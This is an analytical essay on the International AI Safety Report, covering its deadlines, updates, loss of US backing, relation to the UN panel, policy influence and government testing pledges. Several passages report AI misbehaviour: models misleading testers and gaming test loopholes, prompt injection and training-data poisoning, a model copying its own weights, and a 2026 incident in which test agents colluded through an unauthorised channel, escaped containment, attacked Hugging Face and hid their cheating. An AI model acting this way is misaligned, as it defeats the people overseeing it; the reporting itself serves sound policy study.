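The interim report strayed slightly into policy advice. In its conclusion, Bengio and the other contributors invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for inaction. They wrote that it implied an urgent need "to put resources into understanding and addressing these risks". This is advice about spending, though it's too vague to favour any particular policy.

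The deadline is the only term on which the verdict depends on the version. Counting from the promise of 2 November 2023, the dates fall like this:

| Event | Date | Days after the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 197 |
| Seoul summit opens | 21 May 2024 | 201 |
| Cut-off for evidence in the full report | 5 December 2024 | 399 |
| End of the planned fourth quarter | 31 December 2024 | 425 |
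| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 454 |
| Paris summit opens | 10 February 2025 | 466 |

The argument that the promise was kept on time depends on the interim report. Under the statement of November 2023, a synthesis of existing research was due before the next summit, with no minimum length or depth, so the interim report was enough. Seoul is hard to exclude as that summit, because the UK government called the Korean meeting an "AI Safety Summit" in February 2024. The meeting was first planned as wholly virtual, but digital ministers met in person on the second day after national leaders met by video on the first, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*.

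The case for "late" is that the UK promised "the Report", and the people who made the first version called it interim. The government had planned only "initial findings" for Korea, and Bengio admitted that the text had large gaps. A later UK government page even dates the first report to January 2025 and describes the May publication as an interim version of it. On this view, the Seoul summit came and went without the promised report, which appeared one summit late, 253 days after the meeting opened. (Anyone who thinks the next summit was the French one can count the full report as on time.)

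The first case is stronger because the promise should be judged by the terms the UK set in November 2023, and the label "interim" came later. An unlabelled report with the same contents would have met the deadline without much argument. But the UK met it by publishing a thinner report than its contributors wanted, and the full report took more than twice as long.

The UK missed its later target for the full report by 29 days. In May 2024 the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* gave two deadlines, the end of the year and the French summit. The original plan had assumed they would roughly coincide, but France's summit slipped to February. After the Seoul summit, Bengio mentioned only the February date in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Missing the target had little practical effect, because there was no summit in January.

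Delegates may not have read the reports before the summits, even though both were published in time. The interim report came out on a Friday and the Seoul summit opened the following Tuesday, so delegates who hadn't seen a draft had one working day to read 132 pages. They had 12 days to read the 298-page full report before the Paris summit. The UK government added translations of the full report's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on 18 February, a week after that summit ended.

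## The updates, the second edition and the loss of US backing

At Bletchley the UK and its guests also wanted to keep their shared understanding of AI current, though nobody took on a duty to do so. Bengio's team still published two short Key Updates in late 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026, little over a year after the first full report. Over the same period, the report dropped several of its subjects and lost the backing of the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

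### Two Key Updates

In January 2025 Bengio had added his own note on o3 to cover late news. The Key Updates let the whole team cover new developments between editions. In the foreword to the first one, Bengio wrote that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks.

That update came out on 15 October 2025 and covers capabilities and risks. It focuses on reasoning models, which use inference scaling to work through a problem in steps. Developers had made much of the year's progress by training models to do this. The best models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They also answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. Models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%.

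AI agents had improved too. In a year, the length of the software tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours, measured by how long a human would need. But agents did much worse at ordinary office work. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best ones completed 30% of 175 tasks, and on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

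The news on biological weapons was more worrying. The first full report had described one company raising its risk rating for its best model. By October three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that its models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but couldn't rule it out. In one study, AI models did better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers had also seen a few models recognise that they were being tested and give answers that misled the testers, though mostly in laboratory conditions.

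The next Key Update, which the UK government released on 25 November 2025, examined how well companies' safeguards worked. The number of companies with a published safety framework, a document setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, had more than doubled during the year to at least 12. But the safeguards were still easy to break. Attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, which means giving a model an input designed to get around its defences, succeeded about half the time. Other researchers found that 250 malicious documents hidden in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave when it received a particular prompt. Developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models by "unlearning", but anyone could reverse this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

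The updates were useful but came late. Bengio had justified them by pointing to changes that happen within weeks, but the first appeared 259 days after the full report. For most of 2025, the newest version available to ministers contained no evidence from after December 2024, apart from Bengio's note. In practice, the updates served partly as advance chapters of the second edition, which came out only ten weeks after the November update and repeats many of its findings. The writers left one subject, how society can prepare for AI-related harm, for the second edition.

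### What the second edition added

For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and finished in time for the New Delhi summit, where the UK planned to showcase the report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, each wrote a foreword, much as British and French ministers had done together before the Paris summit.

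Bengio said at the launch that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In May 2024, for example, the interim report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. The second edition reports strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

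Testing had also become less reliable. More models could now tell a test from real use, and more found loopholes that let them score well without doing the intended task. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release. The problem had been a tentative laboratory finding in October, but by February Bengio and his colleagues listed it among the year's main developments.

The second edition also aims to be more helpful about the future. Its range of possibilities for 2030 is nearly as wide as the interim report's, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration, but it adds four scenarios developed with the OECD and some numerical forecasts. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists with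 strong forecasting records, gave 8%. Those numbers are more useful to a minister than a statement that experts disagree, even though the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

Two new sections deal with society more than with AI models. One covers resilience, meaning how well institutions can absorb and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The other covers human autonomy, including early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking, and "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness.

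### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

To focus on emerging risks, Bengio and his colleagues dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the first full report had covered. The "AI divide" no longer has a section either, although in 2024 Bengio had asked for more on it and on the environment.

He gave two reasons for the change: evidence is thinnest at the frontier of AI capabilities, so careful analysis is most useful there, and other bodies, above all the UN's new scientific panel, could assess AI's broader effects. The contributors also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had stressed the risks of frontier AI.

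The change brings the report closer to the promise of November 2023, which was about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. But the Declaration also mentions human rights, fairness and privacy, as Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge, so it supports a wider report almost as well.

The new boundary is also hard to apply consistently. AI-generated scams, lost jobs and companion apps all stayed in, though none of them depends on the latest model. AI's environmental impact, by contrast, comes partly from training and running the largest models, which puts it fairly close to the frontier. The better argument for the cut is that a team with a ten-month contract can't assess everything well, and each extra subject takes time from the ones that few others were assessing.

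But leaving the rest to the UN created a gap. The UN panel's members began their term on 12 February 2026, nine days after the second edition came out, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report has seven parts, including one on environmental effects and another on human rights, information and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). So at the New Delhi summit, governments had no current edition of either report that covered these subjects. Xinhua doesn't list copyright among the themes, although the panel may deal with it under a broader heading.

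### How the United States dropped out

In July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, the United States was still taking part. Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce who worked on AI, was on that month's list of Bengio's advisory panel. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone, but both were on the final list in February. Australia's seat went to Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

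Later publications narrow down when the United States left:

| Date | Publication | Countries on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | Membership list | 30, including the United States |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 30, not named individually |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 30, not named individually |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | 29, without the United States |

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), also gives the number as 29. The change therefore became public between late November and early February. The decision could be older, because the Key Updates may have reused a standard paragraph about the panel.

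Bengio confirmed the departure when the second edition came out. According to him, the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. ("Sign" is a loose word here, since governments only agree to be listed.)

A casual reader could easily miss the change, because the second edition's introductory pages refer to experts from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is still true, since 29 countries plus the EU, the UN and the OECD make 32. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report used the same wording in a November press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, when the official count was still 30, so it would be unfair to assume that someone chose the phrase to hide the loss.

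Nobody has confirmed why the United States left, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. Officials, who had read drafts before refusing, may have disliked something in the text, but they have not publicly objected to any passage. Another possibility is that the decision was part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

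A third possibility is that the administration objected to the very idea of an international assessment centred on AI safety. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States had demanded the recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation. At the New Delhi summit that month, the US official Michael Kratsios said the international discussion had "evolved", pointing to the meeting's change of name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", SpaceDaily reported.

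The UN vote makes a broad objection seem more likely than a dispute over a few paragraphs. A government with that narrower complaint could have asked for a footnote, as Ireland's nominee had done in 2024. But the vote concerned a different body, and it doesn't show whether the objection was to international institutions or to the subject.

The departure did little damage to the work itself. The United States had no veto over the report, and there is no public record of it paying for the report. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write the second edition, American AI companies still reviewed it, and China stayed on the panel. But the report lost an official in Washington whose job included promoting its findings there, and it could no longer be presented to other governments as having the support of the country with the most advanced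 AI industry.

### The search for a permanent home

The UK government had agreed to house the Secretariat only until countries chose a permanent home. Since January 2025, the report has gained its own website, and the government has withdrawn its page for the 2025 edition and directs readers to the new site for updates and future reports. Nothing else is known to have moved. It is unclear whether countries have come any closer to choosing a home since the second edition came out. The known contract for Bengio's writers ended the month after that edition.

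The UN panel is an obvious candidate. It already has much of the stability that the report lacks, and no minister in London has to renew it every year. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, its 40 members serve until February 2029, and it must report every year, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity.

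The panel has also been faster than many people would expect of the UN. It published its preliminary report 139 days after its members' term began, whereas Bengio's first team needed 197 days from the promise at Bletchley to the interim report. (Counting from the resolution that created the panel, the UN took 309 days.)

The overlap between Bengio's two projects is also growing. The UN panel has warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, which is close to the "evidence dilemma" in Bengio's report. Other researchers already use the two together; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 paper, cites both in a single note.

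Merging the report with the UN panel's would give it a home but could create other problems. The UN panel covers everything from education to child safety, so risks from frontier AI would have to compete for space. The merged report would also be no more likely to regain the support of the United States, which voted against the panel. The rules that give Bengio the final say over his report would not automatically apply at the UN.

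Keeping the two reports separate also has a drawback. Governments may wonder why they need two annual reports led by the same person, especially if the UN's is permanent and the UK's needs new funding each time. Having Bengio in both roles should prevent needless contradictions, but it also means that governments can't treat agreement between the reports as independent confirmation.

### How quickly the second edition aged

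One way to judge whether an annual report can keep up with AI is to check how long its statements about what AI could not do stayed true. This test is harsh, since progress can only make such statements outdated, but policymakers are likely to rely on them when deciding what can wait.

In February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI had conducted from start to finish, and systems tended to lose track of what they were doing during long operations. On 23 September, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that uncontrolled AI agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks".

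He didn't name a company in that passage, but the description fits a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills and had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The second edition had mostly discussed criminals and governments using AI as a tool, but these agents acted against their instructions, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

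The same events weakened the second edition's statement that AI systems had shown only rudimentary forms of behaviour relevant to loss of control, such as evading oversight, in specific laboratory settings. When systems tried it, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. By September, Bengio was describing agents that had escaped their containment, tried to avoid detection and changed their answers to hide their cheating. His report's broader conclusion was that existing systems couldn't cause a full loss of control, meaning one with no clear path to regaining it. That conclusion still held after July, because people did regain control, but the evidence behind it no longer came only from the laboratory.

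AI advanced at least as fast in mathematics. According to the second edition, most experts agreed in February that general-purpose AI could not solve mathematical problems requiring novel insight. Forecasters gave an even chance that by 2030 models would correctly answer 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. On 21 July, 168 days after the second edition was published, *AISN #77*, a newsletter about AI developments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the solution of a longstanding open problem. By November AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

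Two of these limits held for less than six months after publication, and the third needed serious qualification. The warnings held up much better. The second edition had described models that exploit loopholes in tests and agents that could work alone for longer and longer, and both trends continued in the Hugging Face attack. A minister would have been reasonably well prepared for July by following the trends in the report, but not by relying on its list of things AI couldn't do.

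Key Updates are meant to correct this sort of problem. The first full report received both of its updates within 300 days. The second edition passed that age at the end of November 2026, apparently without an update, and no third edition seems to have appeared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* still cites the February text, with an access date of 21 October.

This doesn't necessarily mean the series has ended. Every version except the Key Updates has come out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. If the third edition is timed to that summit instead of a yearly schedule, governments will be using the February 2026 text for about 16 months.

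## Whether governments share and use the evidence

Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of AI that would inform their policies, and publishing a report doesn't guarantee either. Better tests are whether experts agree more than they did, whether governments accept the experts' findings, and whether anyone uses those findings to make decisions. Experts now agree more on some questions but not on others. Summit texts no longer mention the report, and most of the evidence that it has influenced laws is second-hand.

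### Where experts have converged

Loss of control and biological weapons make good test cases, because every full edition covers both.

| Edition | Loss of control | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Experts disagree on how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent | No strong evidence that existing AI adds to the risk |
| First full report, January 2025 | Opinion "varies greatly", from implausible to likely | AI sometimes plans better than experts do, and one company raises its risk rating |
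| Second edition, February 2026 | Opinion still "varies greatly" | Evidence of real-world help is "mixed", and several companies can't rule it out |

Experts seem no closer to agreement on loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts in 2026 thought even human extinction was plausible. Others expected that AI systems would never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

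The second edition explains the disagreement better. It breaks the risk into three conditions: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts who disagree can now identify which condition they disagree about, and researchers can test each one separately. In one laboratory study, for example, researchers showed a model what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the model copied them to new servers. That is evidence about ability, but it doesn't show how much access companies will give their models.

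Experts' reading of the evidence on biological weapons changed much more. By 2026 a new study had found that models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on harmless tasks that resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, used weaker models and may have had unrepresentative participants.

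Experts still disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Some argued that a novice would struggle to get the equipment and materials and to do the laboratory work. The question is hard to settle by experiment, because researchers who test AI on real weapons development could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention.

The report itself probably caused little of this change, which came from new experiments that Bengio's team collected. Comparing the wording is also a crude test, because many of the writers changed between editions and "varies greatly" could describe very different ranges of opinion.

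Some more direct evidence suggests that the report has helped. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among AI governance specialists for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants thought that international forums had converged on the main risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. But the speakers are anonymous, and people who attend such meetings are more likely than most officials to have read either report.

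### What governments signed

The texts governments agreed at later summits are a natural place for them to have acknowledged the report's findings, if they accepted them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts from Seoul. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains the New Delhi text.

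| Text | Who agreed to it | Mention of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None in the main text |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same | Leaders intend to use it and similar assessments to guide policy |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Ministers "note" the interim report and look forward to the final one |
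| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None |

The Statement of Intent has the strongest wording. In it, the leaders affirmed their intention to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is a pledge about how governments will act, though "where appropriate" makes it almost impossible to break. The United States agreed to the statement in May 2024 but had withdrawn its backing from the report by February 2026.

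The ministers promised less. They only "noted" the interim report, which in a diplomatic text means acknowledging that it exists. They also recognised that future AI models could pose severe risks by helping people make biological weapons or by evading human oversight. This is consistent with the interim report, but the Bletchley Declaration had already raised similar concerns, so the ministers could have written it without reading the report.

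Before the Paris summit, Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* said the first full report would inform the coming diplomatic discussions. Kyle and Chappaz, the British and French ministers, wrote in the report's foreword that it "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit. Delegates may well have discussed the report, but the final statement doesn't mention it, although it praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and supports the planned UN panel. The UK, which had the most reason to ask for a mention, didn't sign the statement.

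The declaration that governments agreed on in New Delhi contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". In it they "take note of" several new charters, platforms and playbooks, but they do not mention the International AI Safety Report, even though India's own minister had written a foreword to its second edition and the UK was among those endorsing the declaration.

These omissions don't amount to a rejection of the findings. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as endorsed the Seoul ministerial text, and many of them had never nominated anyone to the report's panel. Governments may also accept the evidence but care more about something else. Before the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping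 countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

Individual governments have been more receptive. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote in his foreword that global frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature" and that the evidence had significant gaps, which is close to what the experts found. The Australian government summarises the findings of the second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, on a web page and concludes that policymakers, among others, need to adopt appropriate risk management. Both accept the general message without tying it to a particular decision.

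### Traces in laws and codes

When officials cite the report in a law, they show that they knew about it. To show that the report influenced the law, someone would need evidence that the law would have been different without it, such as a revised draft or an official's explanation of the change.

The most promising example of a government using the evidence is SB 53, a Californian law on companies that develop frontier AI. Its rules on reporting incidents cover four categories of risk. Tanner and colleagues write that these rules draw on the International AI Safety Report and on California's own report on frontier AI. They don't say which parts came from which report, so California's own experts may have been the main influence.

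China may be another case. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and that officials or researchers there were using them to track risks. The summary of the discussion doesn't name the law. If they are right, a major AI power has adopted some of the report's vocabulary, though a government can use the categories without accepting how serious the risks are. The report has also received a little attention outside government. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced the second edition to Chinese readers for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

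In Europe, people who worked on the report also helped write the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which guides companies on how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's chapter on safety and security, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full report, was one of his vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired another. They probably took what they had learned from one project to the other. But they were experts on the subject before the report existed, so the Code might look much the same without the report.

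A policy that resembles the report's content is even weaker evidence that a government used the report. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The scheme fits many of the report's concerns, but the administration had stopped backing the report, and Tanner and colleagues mention no connection between the two.

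In the UK, Kyle cited the report to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, mainly to show that the government had kept a promise. None of these cases shows that the report changed a decision. Such influence is hard to detect, because officials who change their minds after reading a report rarely announce it. Still, the public evidence for the report's influence currently consists of one plausible but undocumented example in California, some shared vocabulary in China and a few shared experts in Europe.

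### The evidence dilemma

A minister who accepts every finding may still not know what to do, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting for firm evidence may allow harm to happen first. The first full report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

To judge whether a rule is worth its cost, a government would need to know how likely the disaster is and how likely the rule is to prevent it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a rule costs £1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing £50 billion. Judged only by expected costs, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If the rule would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 4%.

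For the most serious risks, nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. Expert opinion on loss of control ranges from "implausible" to "likely", so experts would fall on both sides of almost any threshold. The effect of the rule is uncertain too. In his foreword to the November 2025 Key Update, published by the UK government, Bengio wrote that it was often unclear how well existing measures prevented harm, and that their effectiveness varied over time and between uses.

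Waiting for better evidence is sensible when it will arrive in time to be used, but a poor choice when the harm could be sudden or irreversible. Releasing an open-weight model, for example, can't be undone.

Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act. The first full report described early-warning systems, in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

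The EU's Code combines the two approaches. Companies define levels of risk, describe the safeguards they would need at each level and estimate when their models will reach it. They also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, and companies are expected to take account of current trends in AI development when they identify risks.

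Such rules still depend on tests that can detect the danger, which is a growing weakness because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, but it can still help with the evidence. The second edition lists the main gaps in the evidence on each risk, which can help governments decide what research to fund. It also contains facts that point towards particular policies. For example, it describes ordering synthetic DNA as probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen, which is a good reason to consider screening those orders.

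The report is less helpful on the decision itself. Its section on loss of control ends by warning that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it may increase the risk if safeguards fail, which most ministers could have worked out already. Without recommending either option, the report could estimate how much benefit each would sacrifice and how much risk it would remove. Governments would still have to choose how much risk to accept, but they would understand the options better.

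The main argument against making recommendations is that they would make the evidence look political. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs of the UN panel, one of whom is Bengio, declined to make any for this reason. This argument is fairly strong for a report that needs both China and American companies to keep taking part, although leaving out recommendations didn't keep the US government's support.

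Some readers see recommendations in the report anyway. The second edition lists ways to make society more resilient, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools to detect AI-generated content. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, presents these as things the report "calls for".

### Criticisms of the report

Ireland's panel member thought that the interim report was too negative, and anyone who shares that view could point to how the space in later editions is divided. Loss of control and biological and chemical attacks are the most extreme risks covered. Together they take up 19 of the 88 pages on risks in the first full report and 15 of the 52 in the second edition, an increase from 22% to 29%. (These counts leave out open-weight models, which moved to another chapter.)

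Both of these sections got shorter, so the increase came from dropping other subjects. The second edition also states that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control. Page counts are a poor guide to emphasis, because a disputed risk takes longer to explain than a well-understood one. But because the report is narrower, a minister who reads only this report will get a more alarming picture of AI than one who also reads about its broader effects and benefits.

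People who think catastrophe is likely could make the opposite complaint, because "varies greatly" could mean that half of experts are seriously worried or that only a handful are. There is no consensus to report, but Bengio and his colleagues could publish a range of estimates, as they did for the pace of AI progress. That would also make it easier to tell whether opinion had changed between editions.

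The sources are a better reason for concern. In the interim report, Bengio and his team acknowledged that not all of them were peer reviewed and listed what they looked for instead, including a description of the methods, an acknowledgment of their limits and good-faith responses to possible objections. A company's account of its own product may not meet that standard.

One example is the study that found substantial help with biological weapons tasks. The second edition takes it from an Anthropic document, which it also cites for the safeguards on the company's Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it isn't obvious which way that interest would bias the study. Evidence of danger could put off customers and invite regulation, but it could also make the model seem impressive and the company seem responsible.

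The practical defence of citing companies' own documents is that companies have the best access to their newest models, including versions without safeguards. The second edition marks references to companies' own model documents with an asterisk, so careful readers can discount them. It also uses tests by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute's work on whether models could copy themselves. The institute is independent of the companies, but it hosts the report's Secretariat.

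A newer complaint is that the report overlaps with the UN panel's work. The panel's preliminary report covers some of the same risks, including biosecurity and threats to people's autonomy, and also finds gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. It also has a larger audience, since the panel presented it at a UN meeting open to all 193 member states. Defenders of having both reports can reply that the UN's is broader and so has less space for technical detail on frontier risks. Some governments may also find a warning more credible if the UN repeats it.

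But Bengio's position in both projects makes it harder to separate evidence from advocacy. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, a news item from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he calls for "a coordinated international and democratic approach" to AI. Many people share that view, but a government that disagrees could use it to question the neutrality of both reports.

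A final complaint is that hardly anyone outside the field has heard of the report. This matters less than it would for a public information campaign, because the report is written for policymakers, but politicians have less reason to act on evidence that voters don't know about. The first full report warned against fatalism and stressed that people's choices would determine the future of AI. A year and a half later, participants in the Brookings discussion described a widespread feeling among the public in Western countries that AI's course was inevitable.

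## What became of the promises about conduct

People often say that governments delivered the report promised at the AI summits but that nobody kept the promises about conduct. This claim can be tested against three pledges. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed to a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

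The table separates what governments owed from what companies owed, since only the government pledges bear directly on whether governments keep their word.

| Pledge | Wording | Who owed it | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan, governments | They "plan" to invest in testing and recognise a role in seeing that outsiders test models | 10 countries and the EU | None | The UK tested over 30 models by December 2025, and the US completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Largely kept by the UK and the US, unclear for the rest |
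| Bletchley testing plan, companies | They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests | 10 companies | None | Several shared models before release, but not every time | Partly fulfilled, with no written duty to give access |
| Seoul thresholds, governments | They "plan to collaborate", with the "ambition" of developing proposals | 27 countries and the EU | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Work was under way in November 2024, but no joint proposals are known | Apparently missed |
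| Seoul commitments, publishing a framework | They "undertake" to publish | 16 companies, later 20 | The Paris summit | 12 published | Kept by 12 of 20 |
| Seoul commitments, following the framework | They will "adhere" to the commitments | The same companies | None | Some restraint, some lapses and few outside checks | Mostly impossible to verify |

The testing plan was mainly a pledge about conduct, and two governments did much of what they had described. The thresholds pledge centred on a deliverable, a set of proposals due by a known date, and those proposals seem never to have appeared.

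### What the testing plan committed anyone to

The UK government's publicity made the testing plan sound much stronger than the formal statement it published the same day. In the government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Rishi Sunak called the plan a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. In the formal statement, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing and will "plan to collaborate" with one another. They also plan to share results with countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so safely. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before but was not part of this plan.

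Governments still took on more than the companies did. They recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, and agreed that these tests should happen before and after deployment. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to design and run safety tests, but none of them promised in the text to give the UK, or any other government, a model before releasing it.

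The best-known accusation against the companies is that they broke that promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. A House of Commons committee took up the complaint in May, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access, and said such a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley.

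Under the published wording, a company that kept a new model from the British testers did not break a promise, so "reported" was the right word. Companies may still have given the UK private assurances, and Sunak's description encouraged people to expect access.

### How much testing took place

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, completed its first task, which was to be ready for the next generation of models. In May 2024 it wrote that it had already tested one frontier model before deployment.

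By that November the institute had evaluated 16 models, according to *Our First Year*, an account by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it, and it had carried out several joint tests with its American counterpart. The institute uses automated sets of questions to gauge quickly what a model can do, and has specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities. It also runs trials in which novices or students attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI, to measure how much the model helps them.

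The total passed 30 by December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute therefore tested at roughly the same pace in its second year as in its first.

The American institute, now part of the Trump administration, has also kept going. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. Developers often give it versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got around those safeguards.

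So testing continued after a change of government in both countries. That is better evidence of commitment than the tests of the first few months, when the politicians who made the promise were still in office.

An outsider can't work out from these totals what share of frontier models went through a government test before release, because both institutes also assess models that are already public and neither total comes with a list of the models the institute could not test in time. Not all of them did, since Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the British institute access.

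It is also hard to check whether governments shared their results. Up to December 2025, the British institute had mostly shared its findings only through government channels and with the companies concerned. Ilott and Leung explain that results often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public cannot tell which other countries learned what.

Much less is known about the other governments in the plan. Ten countries or blocs had an AI safety institute or something equivalent by November 2024, but having an institute doesn't guarantee access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received Mythos for safety testing, according to The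 Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so France, Germany and Japan did not receive it for testing even though they had joined the same plan at Bletchley. The British institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### The American request of September 2026

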